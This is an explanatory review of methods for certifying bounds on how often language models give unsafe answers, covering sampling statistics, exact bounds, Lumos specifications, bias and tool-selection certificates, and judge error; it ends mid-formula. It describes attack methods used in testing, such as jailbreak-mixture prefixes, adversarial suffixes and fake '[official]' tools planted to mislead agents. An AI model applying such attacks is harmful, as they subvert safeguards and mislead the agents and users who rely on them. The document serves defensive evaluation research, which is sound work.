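# Certifying the safety of language model outputs: methods, guarantees and limits

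## What it means to certify a property of a model's answers

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text that a user or developer gives it. Certifying a property of such a model means proving a bound on how often its answers break a stated rule over a stated set of prompts. Developers usually report only how a model scored on the prompts they happened to test. Research on certification draws on the statistics of sampling and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves that hardware and software meet their specifications.

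A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the model over the text so far, a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, y_L to a prompt x is therefore a product:

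Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

The probability of a bad answer is the sum of these products over all the answers that break the rule. Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's home address. The model begins its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.97 and with "Sure" with probability 0.03. Half of the answers that begin with "Sure" contain the address, as do one in a thousand of those that begin with "Sorry". The probability of a bad answer is then 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.001, or about 1.6%. A tester who asked the question ten times would have about an 85% chance of never seeing the address.

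"The model is safe" is a poor claim to try to prove, because safety training makes bad answers rare but seldom reduces their probability to exactly zero, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) also assume that every model will give a biased answer to some prompt, and conclude that certification has to be quantitative. The claim to prove becomes "the probability of a bad answer is at most p". (Some researchers bound the probability of an acceptable answer instead, which is one minus the same number.) Researchers bound this probability because they can't compute it by listing every answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ sequences of only 32 tokens.

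Benchmarks and red teaming, two older ways of testing, do not establish how likely a model is to fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts on which testers score a model. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues object that a benchmark covers a limited number of prompts, some of which may have leaked into the model's training data, and that its score carries no guarantee for any other prompt. Red teaming is a search, by people or programs, for prompts that make a model fail. Finding such prompts proves that failures exist but does not show how common they are. A certificate is a proved statement that the failure rate of a named model lies within given bounds, for a specified set of prompts, checker and decoding setting.

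### The parts of a certificate

The definition includes each item because the failure rate depends on it. For example, further training changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and so changes the probabilities of its answers. A certificate for one version therefore does not apply to the next, which matters when a developer updates a product's model without changing its name.

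The decoding setting covers how the software turns the model's probabilities into text, above all the temperature. At temperature 1 the software samples from those probabilities directly; at a lower temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which favours likely tokens. In the example above, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the chance of "Sure" from 3% to about 0.7%. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers from one model to one prompt and found no harmful answer at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. The setting also includes any length limit, since a model that stops after 32 tokens has little room to say anything dangerous.

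A specification consists of the rule that each answer must meet and a prompt distribution, which defines the prompts covered and how likely each one is. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues put the number of possible prompts at around 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a model that reads 2,000 tokens. That is too many to list, so a specification usually gives a procedure that a program can use to draw prompts, such as putting a randomly chosen passage in front of a fixed question. A failure rate means little without the distribution, because the same model may fail rarely on ordinary customers' questions and constantly on jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get round safety training.

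The checker, also called an oracle or a judge, is the procedure that decides whether an answer meets the rule. It may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier, another language model or a human moderator. In every case, the proof concerns the checker's verdicts, not harm itself. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a method for computing exact bounds, concede that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, and reply that benchmarks and red teaming depend on the same checkers. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers a benchmark, but the checker's mistakes might still hurt users.

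A certificate also includes a bound on the model's failure rate and, if it rests on random samples, a confidence level, commonly 95%. People easily confuse the two numbers. A 95% confidence level means that if the procedure were used repeatedly, at least 95% of the intervals it produced would contain the true failure rate. The phrase "safe with 95% confidence" is therefore almost meaningless without a bound on that rate.

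Developers publish claims such as "the model passed 98% of our safety tests". This claim omits the version of the weights, the temperature, the number and source of the tests, and who or what graded the answers. It gives a score, whereas a certificate would give a bound on the failure rate, and that bound depends heavily on the number of tests. If the developer drew 50 prompts at random from a stated distribution and one answer failed, the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a failure rate, runs from 0.05% to 10.6% at 95% confidence. With 1,000 prompts and 20 failures, it runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. If the developer picked the prompts by hand, the results don't support any such interval.

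The 98% figure is also ambiguous. The model might fail every time on 2% of the prompts, or one time in fifty on every prompt. In the second case, an attacker can take any prompt and repeat it until the model fails. The average over the distribution is the same in both cases, which is one reason some researchers study single prompts.

A complete claim includes the conditions under which it holds. For example, with 95% confidence, the probability that a named classifier flags the model's answer to a prompt from a published distribution is between 1.2% and 3.1%. This applies to the weights released on a given date, sampled at temperature 1 with answers of at most 500 tokens.

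### Four kinds of guarantee

Researchers use the word "certified" for guarantees of rather different sorts.

A statistical certificate over a prompt distribution comes from testing. The tester draws prompts independently from the distribution, counts the acceptable answers and computes an interval for the true rate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for writing specifications, gives the example of a claim that a model responds safely to prompts meant to elicit harm with probability at least 0.99. The tester only needs to send prompts and read answers, so the method also works on models whose weights are secret.

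A program can compute exact bounds on the failure rate for one prompt from the model's token probabilities. It explores the possible answers and adds up the probabilities of the bad ones it finds. Any bad answers it missed would only raise the total, so the total is a sound lower bound, meaning that the true failure rate is never below it. Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound in this way, and Wadhwa and colleagues compute both lower and upper bounds. These bounds need no confidence level because they don't depend on random sampling. They do require access to the token probabilities, which companies that sell a model as an online service generally do not give in full.

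Other guarantees hold under limited changes to a prompt. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an attacker who appends tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Their procedure, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a maximum of d, runs the filter on every shortened version and labels the whole prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the added tokens can't hide a request that the filter would flag on its own. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure certifiably detected 92% of the harmful prompts in a test set. That figure was measured on a fixed set of prompts, and the proof shows that no suffix within the limit can lower it. The guarantee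 covers only the label on the prompt, not how the model would have answered.

Finally, a developer can enforce a guarantee on each output by building a system around the model that blocks or alters what it produces. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) covers systems that should stay on topic. A deployer who handles ten requests a second and accepts one forbidden off-topic answer a year needs a failure probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per request. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a guardrail, a filter that inspects a model's inputs or outputs, to score each output's risk from 0 to 1, and certifies the risk for a specified generation setting. Such guarantees apply to the whole system, and Wadhwa and colleagues note that they lapse once a developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

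### From image classifiers to prompts

The idea of certifying neural networks is older than today's chatbots. By the mid-2010s researchers knew that tiny changes to a photograph, often invisible to people, could make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) showed pictures of cars that a leading network misclassified as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse after such changes. They defined safety for one decision at a time. The network's decision about an image is safe if it gives the same label throughout a surrounding region of images that a person would put in the same class. They reduced this region to a finite grid of changes so that they could search it exhaustively. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the current form of the definition, which requires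 the network to assign the same label to x and to every input x₀ within a distance ε of x.

Exhaustive search does not scale well. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes an alternative, which is to classify many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and take the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can overturn it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method achieved a certified accuracy of 49% against every change of Euclidean length below 0.5. A change of that size can move one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or every value in the image by an amount too small to see.

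All this works because images that are close together numerically usually have the same meaning. Text has no such space. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for tokens, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". One can turn sentences into vectors and verify a region around a vector, but Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, found that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to any sentence. They call this the embedding gap. The region may also include sentences with a different meaning. In their example, a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and a language model rephrases this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the two vectors are close together, verification may prove that the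 network treats the questions alike when it should distinguish them.

Even a good measure of distance between prompts would fail to capture the threat, because someone typing a jailbreak doesn't need to hide the change, as someone doctoring a photograph of a road sign does. Kumar and colleagues observe that the added text can be gibberish and longer than the request. They cite an attack in which 20 extra tokens cut the share of harmful prompts that GPT-3.5, a model of that period, handled correctly to as little as 16%.

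Language models need a different property from the one certified for classifiers, too. A classifier is robust if its output stays the same when its input changes slightly, but by this definition a chatbot that gave bomb-making instructions in answer to every version of a request would be perfectly robust. A language model also has a distribution over answers rather than a single output that could stay the same. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues report that the verifiers built for classifiers need access to the network's internals and lose so much precision on large models that their results are inconclusive.

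Much of the later work replaces the neighbourhood with a prompt distribution. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues keep part of the older idea in their specifications, which fix a set of prompts and surround it with variants made by adding random prefixes. But the property is now certified to hold with probability at least p for an input drawn at random, rather than for every input nearby. They say that their certificates describe average behaviour and not the worst case, which makes the certificates less useful to anyone worried about a determined attacker.

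### Certified unsafe and certified safe

A certificate can show that a model is safe, by setting a low upper bound on its failure rate, or unsafe, by setting a high lower bound. Most published certificates for language models show that a model is unsafe. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues certify that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, gives unsafe driving advice with a probability of at least 90% in scenes of right turns in the rain. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify lower bounds above 70% on the chance that the worst model gives a catastrophic answer in the conversations they studied. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts for each of two tasks, writing secure code and avoiding toxic language. Of the 3,000 pairs of model and prompt, they certified 1,561 as risky, meaning a failure probability above 10%,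 and 432 as safe; the other 1,007 stayed undecided.

Part of the explanation is that these researchers chose prompts likely to cause failures. Also, a model that fails most of 50 trials is clearly unsafe, whereas one that fails none of them still has an upper bound of 7.1% on its failure rate at 95% confidence, which is too high when a failure means giving out a recipe for a toxin. Finally, a high failure rate on one distribution of jailbreaks reveals a weakness that any attacker can exploit by drawing from the same distribution, but a low rate gives assurance only about prompts drawn from that distribution, and attackers can use others.

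## Stating the property: the prompts covered and the check on each answer

Before anyone can prove that a model "gives safe driving advice", someone has to decide which road scenes the claim covers, how often each kind of scene comes up, what question the model has to answer and which answers count as safe. Researchers have mostly written these decisions into a new script for each study. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues object that such scripts mix the decisions with technical detail, so a policymaker or a safety researcher who is not an engineer can't check them. They designed the Lumos language for writing self-contained specifications, often in about a dozen lines.

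### From an aim to a program

A Lumos program starts from a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In the program for braking in the rain, the nodes are the car, a barrier, an empty road, rain and clear weather, and the edges put either the barrier or the empty road ahead of the car. Each run of the program has four steps.

1. The program draws part of the graph at random. Here it picks the barrier or the empty road, with weights that the programmer sets, and adds the car and the rain.
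2. It writes the labels of these nodes into a template, a sentence with gaps in it. The completed sentence is usually the prompt. In this case it is an instruction to a driving simulator, which draws the scene as someone in the car would see it. The program sends the model this picture with the question "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"
3. It checks the answer. The right answer is "yes" if the program put a barrier in the road and "no" if it didn't, so the check only has to look for the right word in the reply.
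4. It hands the result, a 1 or a 0, to a statistical certifier. An earlier command sets the type of certifier, the number of runs and the confidence level, which are Clopper-Pearson, 200 and 95% in this program.

A graph is more useful when the facts are complicated. For medical questions, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues used PrimeKG, a database of drugs and diseases with over 100,000 nodes and about four million links. Their program draws a drug, a disease the drug treats and a disease that makes the drug dangerous to take. It then writes a multiple-choice question asking which drug treats the first disease but is dangerous for someone with the second. The database supplies the right answer and every other drug that fits, so the program can keep those drugs out of the wrong options. In another program, each node is a question and a path through the graph makes up a conversation.

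The certifier's interval is valid only if the runs are independent and all follow the same distribution. Lumos therefore starts every run from the same state with new random numbers. It also requires that any outside tool a program calls, such as a language model that judges the answers, carry nothing over from one run to the next and behave the same way throughout all the runs. A classifier with fixed weights meets both conditions, but a judge that a company offers online may fail the second, because the company could update it partway through.

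Writing the programs takes little skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial language model, wrote correct Lumos programs for all six properties in the paper from descriptions in English, though the researchers had to refine the descriptions up to three times. Choosing the property is the hard part, as the driving results show.

### What the driving certificates measure

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues certified two models that read images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The table shows their 95% intervals for the probability that a model answers correctly.

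| Scene | Correct answer | Model | Clear noon | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn: is one possible? | Always "yes" | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking: is it necessary to stop? | "Yes" if there is a barrier | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Always "no" | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

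Their headline finding, that Qwen2-VL gives unsafe advice on right turns in the rain, is based on the 3–10% in the table. The road is always clear in these scenes, so an answer is wrong if it fails to say that the turn is possible. In the failure they print, the model advises against turning because of poor visibility, and they comment that rain can make it overly cautious. The certificate proves that the model is unreliable in the rain, but it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous, since declining a safe turn mostly just delays the driver.

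Llava's result for braking in clear weather is more worrying. The model is right at most 30% of the time, and in one case it labelled the road clear when a barrier was straight ahead. The error rate counts both missed barriers and needless stops, which are much less serious. If the program puts a barrier in half the scenes, needless stops account for at most 50 of the 70 or more percentage points of error, so the model missed at least 40% of the barriers. To certify the dangerous error alone, a programmer could change one line so that every scene has a barrier.

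The check can return bounds on a probability instead of a yes or no. In another program, Lumos draws a jailbreak, puts it before a request to complete a private email address, and calls BEAVER, the method for exact bounds, to bound the probability that the model reveals the address. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under such adversarial prompts, averaged over ten specifications, each with its own request. The lower bound is at least 79% for three of the specifications and zero for the other seven. The average is also 24% when the program omits the jailbreaks, so they do not explain the result.

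### Bias under random prefixes

An earlier specification, for bias, checks several answers together because no single answer can break the rule. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues first posted their paper on it in May 2024 and tested models of that period. They sample sets of prompts that are identical except for a word that marks a demographic group, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about an engineer, who is a man in one and a woman in the other. The property is that the answers do not differ in a biased way, which a bias detector checks by comparing them. The researchers exclude questions to which a good answer might depend on the group, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent.

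The distribution comes from random prefixes, with the same prefix added to both prompts in a pair. The simplest sampler generates a string of random tokens. A second builds prefixes from published jailbreaks. It keeps all the instructions of one popular jailbreak, inserts instructions from others with a fixed probability, and occasionally swaps a token for a random one. A third adds noise to the numerical representation of a jailbreak, which works only with models whose internals are open.

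Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues took 250 pairs of prompts about professions and gender, drew 50 prefixes for each pair and computed a 95% interval for the probability of unbiased answers. With prefixes of random tokens, the average interval for every model ran from 92% or 93% to 100%, which is about the highest interval that 50 samples can give. With mixtures of jailbreaks, the average interval was 22% to 42% for Mistral-7B, 44% to 67% for GPT-3.5 and 80% to 96% for GPT-4, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 92% to 100%. GPT-4's result is the best argument for the method, because its answers were unbiased 99.9% of the time when the main jailbreak was used in its original form. A benchmark built on that jailbreak would have missed the bias. However, some models did well partly by refusing to answer, which the detector counts as unbiased.

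*Compared to What?* (2026) criticises benchmarks built on such pairs of prompts for assuming that any difference between two answers is due to the demographic attribute. A model's answers can also change when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, so the paper uses paraphrases as a baseline. This problem matters little for the prompts without prefixes, where the detector flagged well under 1% of the pairs for most models. It matters more under a jailbreak, which might make a model's answers erratic as well as biased. Giving the model the same prompt twice, with the same prefix, would show how often the detector flags a difference that has nothing to do with gender.

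### Tool selection by agents

An agent is a model that acts through other software, such as a calendar or an email program. It has to choose the right tool for each request. In an open registry, anyone can publish a tool with any name and description. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) certify how well agents choose when other people add tools to the pool. A search program selects from about 300 tools the ten that best match the request, and the model chooses one based on their descriptions.

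A second language model acts as the outside publishers. In each round it writes five new tools, taking into account the agent's previous choice, and another program adds details such as "v2" or "[official]". A trial lasts up to ten rounds and succeeds only if the agent chooses acceptably in every one. Yeon and colleagues use 1,000 trials to compute a 95% upper bound on the probability of success. They chose an upper bound because a low one shows that the agent is unreliable under these conditions, however well it does on a benchmark.

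Each of the five specifications had its own rule for an acceptable choice and its own kind of inserted tool. With no inserted tools, the lower bound on how often a model chose acceptably ranged from 69% to 75% across the four models tested. The upper bound was about 20% when the inserted tools were fakes that looked more authoritative than the real one, or near-duplicates that crowded the right tool out of the top ten. It was 65% when the new tools asked for administrator privileges, 73% when their descriptions provoked a refusal, and 75% when they did a related but different job. One agent, asked to book a meeting room, repeatedly chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]", which had a description but no working tool.

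Comparing 20% with 69% overstates the attack's effect, because the first figure requires ten good choices in a row and the second only one. An agent that was right 77% of the time, independently in each round, would get through ten rounds only 7% of the time even without an attack. The rounds are far from independent, though, or the agent could not have come close to 75% over ten rounds of tools for related jobs. A fairer comparison uses a single round, where authoritative-looking fakes cut the upper bound from 81% to 50%, which is still a serious loss.

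### The check on each answer

A string match, like the one in the driving programs, takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same output. It suits questions whose correct answer has a known wording, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. For generated code, the checker is often a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. Judgements about tone or meaning need a trained classifier or a language model acting as a judge, and both make mistakes. The detector for gender bias, a classifier that scores how favourably a text treats a person, agreed with people in 76% of cases. Yeon and colleagues first applied a simple rule to catch obvious failures, then used a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge. People labelled 200 outcomes without seeing the model's judgements, which matched their labels on 186.

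Agreement alone isn't enough to correct a result, because a checker can err in two directions. A detector that mostly misses bias makes models look better than they are, and one that mostly raises false alarms makes them look worse. The correction needs two separate numbers: the detection rate, which is the share of bad answers that the checker flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of good answers that it flags. The answers it flags are a mixture of the two:

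observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Suppose a checker flags 10% of a model's answers, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The true failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, 59 are bad and the checker flags 53 of them, along with 47 of the 941 good ones, so nearly half of the flags are false alarms. When failures are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If a checker flags good and bad answers equally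 often, the formula divides by zero, and the flags provide no information about the failure rate.

### Uncertainty about the checker

The two error rates are estimates based on a sample of answers labelled by people. If people labelled 170 answers in this example, they would find about ten bad ones. A detection rate of 90% would then mean nine out of ten, which has a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 55% to almost 100%. The false-positive rate, eight out of 160, has an interval from 2.2% to 9.6%. Putting the extremes into the formula gives true failure rates from 0.4% to almost 15%, even if the 10% of answers flagged is exact. An interval around 5.9% based only on the number of answers the checker had read would therefore be far too narrow.

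The human labels alone, with ten failures in 170, give an interval of about 3% to 11%, so this crude way of combining them with the checker's verdicts is worse than ignoring the checker. Better methods exist. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that most evaluations report the judge's raw rate without an interval, and constructs intervals that reflect the uncertainty from both the test answers and the human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of answers labelled by both humans and the judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. It estimates the failure rate by constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the values, within set limits, that make all these labels most probable.

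*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead of correcting the result. It converts the highest acceptable failure rate into the rate at which the judge would flag answers from a model exactly at that limit. With the error rates above and a limit of 5%, the new threshold is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 9.25%, so a model with 10% of its answers flagged would not pass. Here too, uncertainty in the judge's error rates makes the threshold uncertain.

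Which of the judge's errors matters more depends on whether the certificate gives an upper or a lower bound. Yeon and colleagues found that their judge had wrongly passed one of 40 outcomes in the test with authoritative-looking fakes. They recomputed the upper bound on success with that share of the trials counted as failures, and it fell from 20% to 18%. But an upper bound on success still holds if the judge is too generous. It may be too low if the judge marks good choices as failures, and the 40 outcomes included one such error. One in 40 is compatible with an error rate as high as 13%, which could raise the bound to about 33%. That is still well below 50%, so their conclusion holds, but the audit was too small to support the more precise figure.

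All these corrections assume that the checker errs at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the rest. A checker calibrated on polite conversation may do much worse on the strange text that jailbreaks produce, so the labelled answers should be responses to prompts from the distribution that the certificate covers.

### Who chooses the distribution

Whoever chooses the distribution can decide the result, so a developer could choose one that produces a flattering certificate. In the bias certificates, Mistral-7B is almost always unbiased after random tokens but mostly biased after mixtures of jailbreaks. For agents, the result also depends on the number of inserted tools. The upper bound on success is 39% with one fake tool per round, 20% with five and 9% with ten.

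The usual reply is that the choice is at least explicit, and anyone who disagrees can change it and run the certification again. A benchmark also depends on a choice of prompts, and its users seldom know how likely those prompts are in practice. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues switch from rain to clear weather by changing a line of the program. Yeon and colleagues show how to alter the distribution to represent a registry that limits how often people can publish, or one in which a curator guarantees that a suitable tool reaches the model. The curator's guarantee raised the upper bound from 20% to 43%, so better search alone would not solve the problem. Some choices hardly matter, however, and doubling the stock of labels like "[official]" moved the bound by at most two percentage points. Repeating a certification is fairly quick. A bias certificate takes a minute or two, and 1,000 trials of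 ten rounds took about three and a half hours on four graphics processors.

I find this reply convincing for specifications like the driving ones, which a reader can take in at a glance.

It is weaker for the tool-selection distribution, which consists of whatever a particular language model writes in response to a particular prompt. Other researchers can reproduce that distribution, but nobody can tell what it contains by reading the program. An explicit choice of distribution also doesn't reveal how many others the developer tried first. A developer who certified a model on twenty distributions and published only the best result would have a misleading certificate, even if the specification was valid. A customer or regulator can prevent this by fixing the distribution beforehand.

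## What sampled answers prove about untested prompts

Once the distribution and the checker are chosen, most statistical certificates use the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, to turn a count of failures into a bound on the failure rate.

### From a count to an interval

Let D(x) be the probability of drawing prompt x, and f(x) the probability that the model's answer to x fails the check. In one trial the tester draws a prompt, samples one answer and checks it. The trial fails with probability

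p = Σ D(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all the prompts. This p is the failure rate that the certificate bounds. If n trials are independent, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(X = k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail.

The tester knows the count and wants to know p. Clopper and Pearson's method is to go through every possible value of p and discard those that would make the observed count surprising. At 95% confidence, a value is too high if a count this low or lower would occur less than 2.5% of the time. It is too low if a count this high or higher would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The remaining values form the interval, and its ends solve two equations:

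Pr(X ≤ k), computed with p_high, = 0.025
Pr(X ≥ k), computed with p_low, = 0.025

Suppose 50 answers include no failures. The method discards any failure rate p that would give this result with probability below 2.5%. It discards 8%, because a model that failed 8% of the time would give this result with probability 0.92^50, or 1.5%. It keeps 5%, because 0.95^50 is 7.7%. The upper end of the range is 7.1%, where (1 − p)^50 = 0.025. The lower end is zero, because a model that never fails would also give this result.

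With one failure in 50 answers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate p solves (1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 = 0.025, which gives 10.6%. The lower end solves 1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.025, which gives 0.05%. The single failure proves that the rate isn't zero, but it is compatible with rates from about one in 2,000 answers to about one in ten.

The method produces intervals that contain the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. An interval lies entirely below the true rate only when the number of failures is so low that the chance of seeing that many or fewer is at most 2.5%. The same limit applies to intervals entirely above the true rate, so the interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage is usually higher than 95%. If the true rate is 2%, an interval from 50 samples misses it only when four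 or more answers fail, which happens 1.8% of the time.

Nazeri and colleagues point out that the lower end stays at zero until the first failure turns up. A well-trained model may give an enormous number of good answers before that happens, so they search for bad answers instead.

### How many clean samples a low bound takes

Someone who only wants to show that a model is safe needs no lower end. A one-sided interval puts the whole 5% on the upper side, so after n samples without a failure the bound solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

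p_high = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 clean samples, this gives 5.8% instead of 7.1%. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and log 0.05 is about −3.0, so the bound is roughly 3/n. To certify a rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs log 0.05 / log 0.999 = 2,994.2 samples, rounded up to 2,995, and all of them must be clean.

| Failure rate to certify | Clean samples at 95% confidence | Clean samples at 99% confidence |
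|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

More confidence is cheap, since going from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many samples again. A lower failure rate is expensive, because every factor of ten in the rate costs a factor of ten in samples. (A bound of one in a billion would take about three billion, so sampling alone is no way to rule out a catastrophe.)

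The test is also harder to pass than it looks from the table. A model that fails once in 2,000 answers has half the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 samples without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail less than about once in 28,000 answers. A tester who expects an occasional failure can plan a larger test of about 4,740 samples, where one failure still leaves the bound below 1 in 1,000.

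The tester has to choose the number of samples beforehand. Someone who plans 2,995 samples, sees a failure and then extends the test to 4,740 has given the model two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds. In the extreme case, a tester starts again after every failure until 50 clean answers come in a row. A model that fails 10% of the time produces such a run after about 1,900 draws on average, and a tester who reported only those 50 answers would "certify" a failure rate below 7.1%.

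### Every prompt in the distribution

The formulas use the number of samples but not the number of prompts the distribution covers. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they certify conversations of five questions drawn from a pool of 100. About nine billion sequences are possible if no question repeats, and they test 50 for each certificate. Those 50 samples would give an equally tight bound if only nine thousand sequences were possible, for the same reason that an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

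They argue that a lower bound of 40% means that at least 40% of sequences can produce a catastrophic answer, whereas a benchmark with 20 attack sequences can reveal at most 20 such cases. The 40% claim is right if all sequences are equally likely, since the average chance of a catastrophic answer can't reach 40% unless at least 40% of sequences can produce one. If some sequences are more likely than others, the 40% is a share of the total probability rather than of the sequences, and a few very likely sequences could account for all of it.

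An upper bound on the average failure rate limits the share of prompts that fail often, but it doesn't show which prompts these are or how badly the worst one fails. If the average is at most 1%, then prompts that fail at least half the time make up at most 2% of the distribution, because a larger share would push the average above 1% by itself. A prompt that comes up once in a million draws and fails every time adds only one in a million to the average, and a test with 2,995 samples has a 0.3% chance of including it. An attacker who finds this prompt can use it repeatedly without making the certificate false.

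Random sampling bounds only the average across prompts, and how useful that bound is depends on whether users send prompts in roughly the proportions the certificate covers.

### When users follow another distribution

A certificate for one distribution does carry over to another, with an error that depends on how far apart they are. The usual measure is the total variation distance. For a certified distribution D and a distribution E that users actually follow, it is half the sum of the differences in probability:

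TV(D, E) = ½ Σ |D(x) − E(x)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompt in common. It also equals the largest possible gap between the probabilities that D and E give to any set of prompts. The failure rates under the two distributions differ by

p_E − p_D = Σ (E(x) − D(x)) f(x)

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is greatest when the model always fails on the prompts that are more likely under E and never fails on the others. The sum is then exactly the total variation distance, so

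p_E ≤ p_D + TV(D, E)

Suppose a shop tests its chatbot on 299 typical customer questions, finds no failures and certifies a failure rate below 1%. After the launch, 2% of prompts contain a jailbreak, and the other 98% follow the certified distribution. The distance between the certified and live distributions is 2%, so the failure rate is at most 3% even if every jailbreak works. If a failure means quoting the wrong returns policy, and the shop can tolerate a 5% failure rate, the old certificate is still good enough.

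An attacker might send only jailbreaks. The certified distribution contains none, so the distance between the two distributions is 1 and the bound on the attacker's success rate is 101%. The model could therefore refuse every jailbreak or none of them. Results can change greatly between distributions that hardly overlap. Mistral-7B's bias certificates, for example, were excellent with random prefixes but poor with jailbreaks.

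Because the distance is added to the bound, even a small shift can raise a very low bound many times over. The shop's 2% of jailbreaks would raise a certified 0.1% to 2.1%. A different inequality works better when the same prompts come up in new proportions. If no prompt becomes more than c times as likely, every term in the sum for the failure rate grows by at most a factor of c, so p_E ≤ c × p_D. For example, if medical questions go from 10% to 20% of the prompts and all other prompts shrink in proportion, the distance is 10%, which raises a bound of 0.1% to 10.1%. The second inequality gives a bound of 0.2%, because c is 2.

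Both inequalities require knowledge that a developer seldom has. Almost every prompt in a log of real conversations occurs only once, so two logs of the same users would have few prompts in common and would look almost completely different. The distance is easier to work out between distributions that people define by programs, like those that Chaudhary and colleagues write in Lumos, where changing one weight changes the probabilities by a known amount. (Conformal risk control, a method for setting a filter's threshold from samples, has the same trouble when the prompts change.)

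### Prompts from a few shared seeds

Test writers often start with a few hand-written prompts, or seeds, and have a language model reword each one many times. If 20 seeds with 50 rewordings each yield 1,000 prompts, and the tested model fails on none of them, the formula for independent samples gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if rewordings of the same seed always pass or fail together, the tester has made only 20 independent observations. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, and it holds only if the seeds were drawn at random from a wider distribution.

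Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the number of independent samples that a clustered sample is worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

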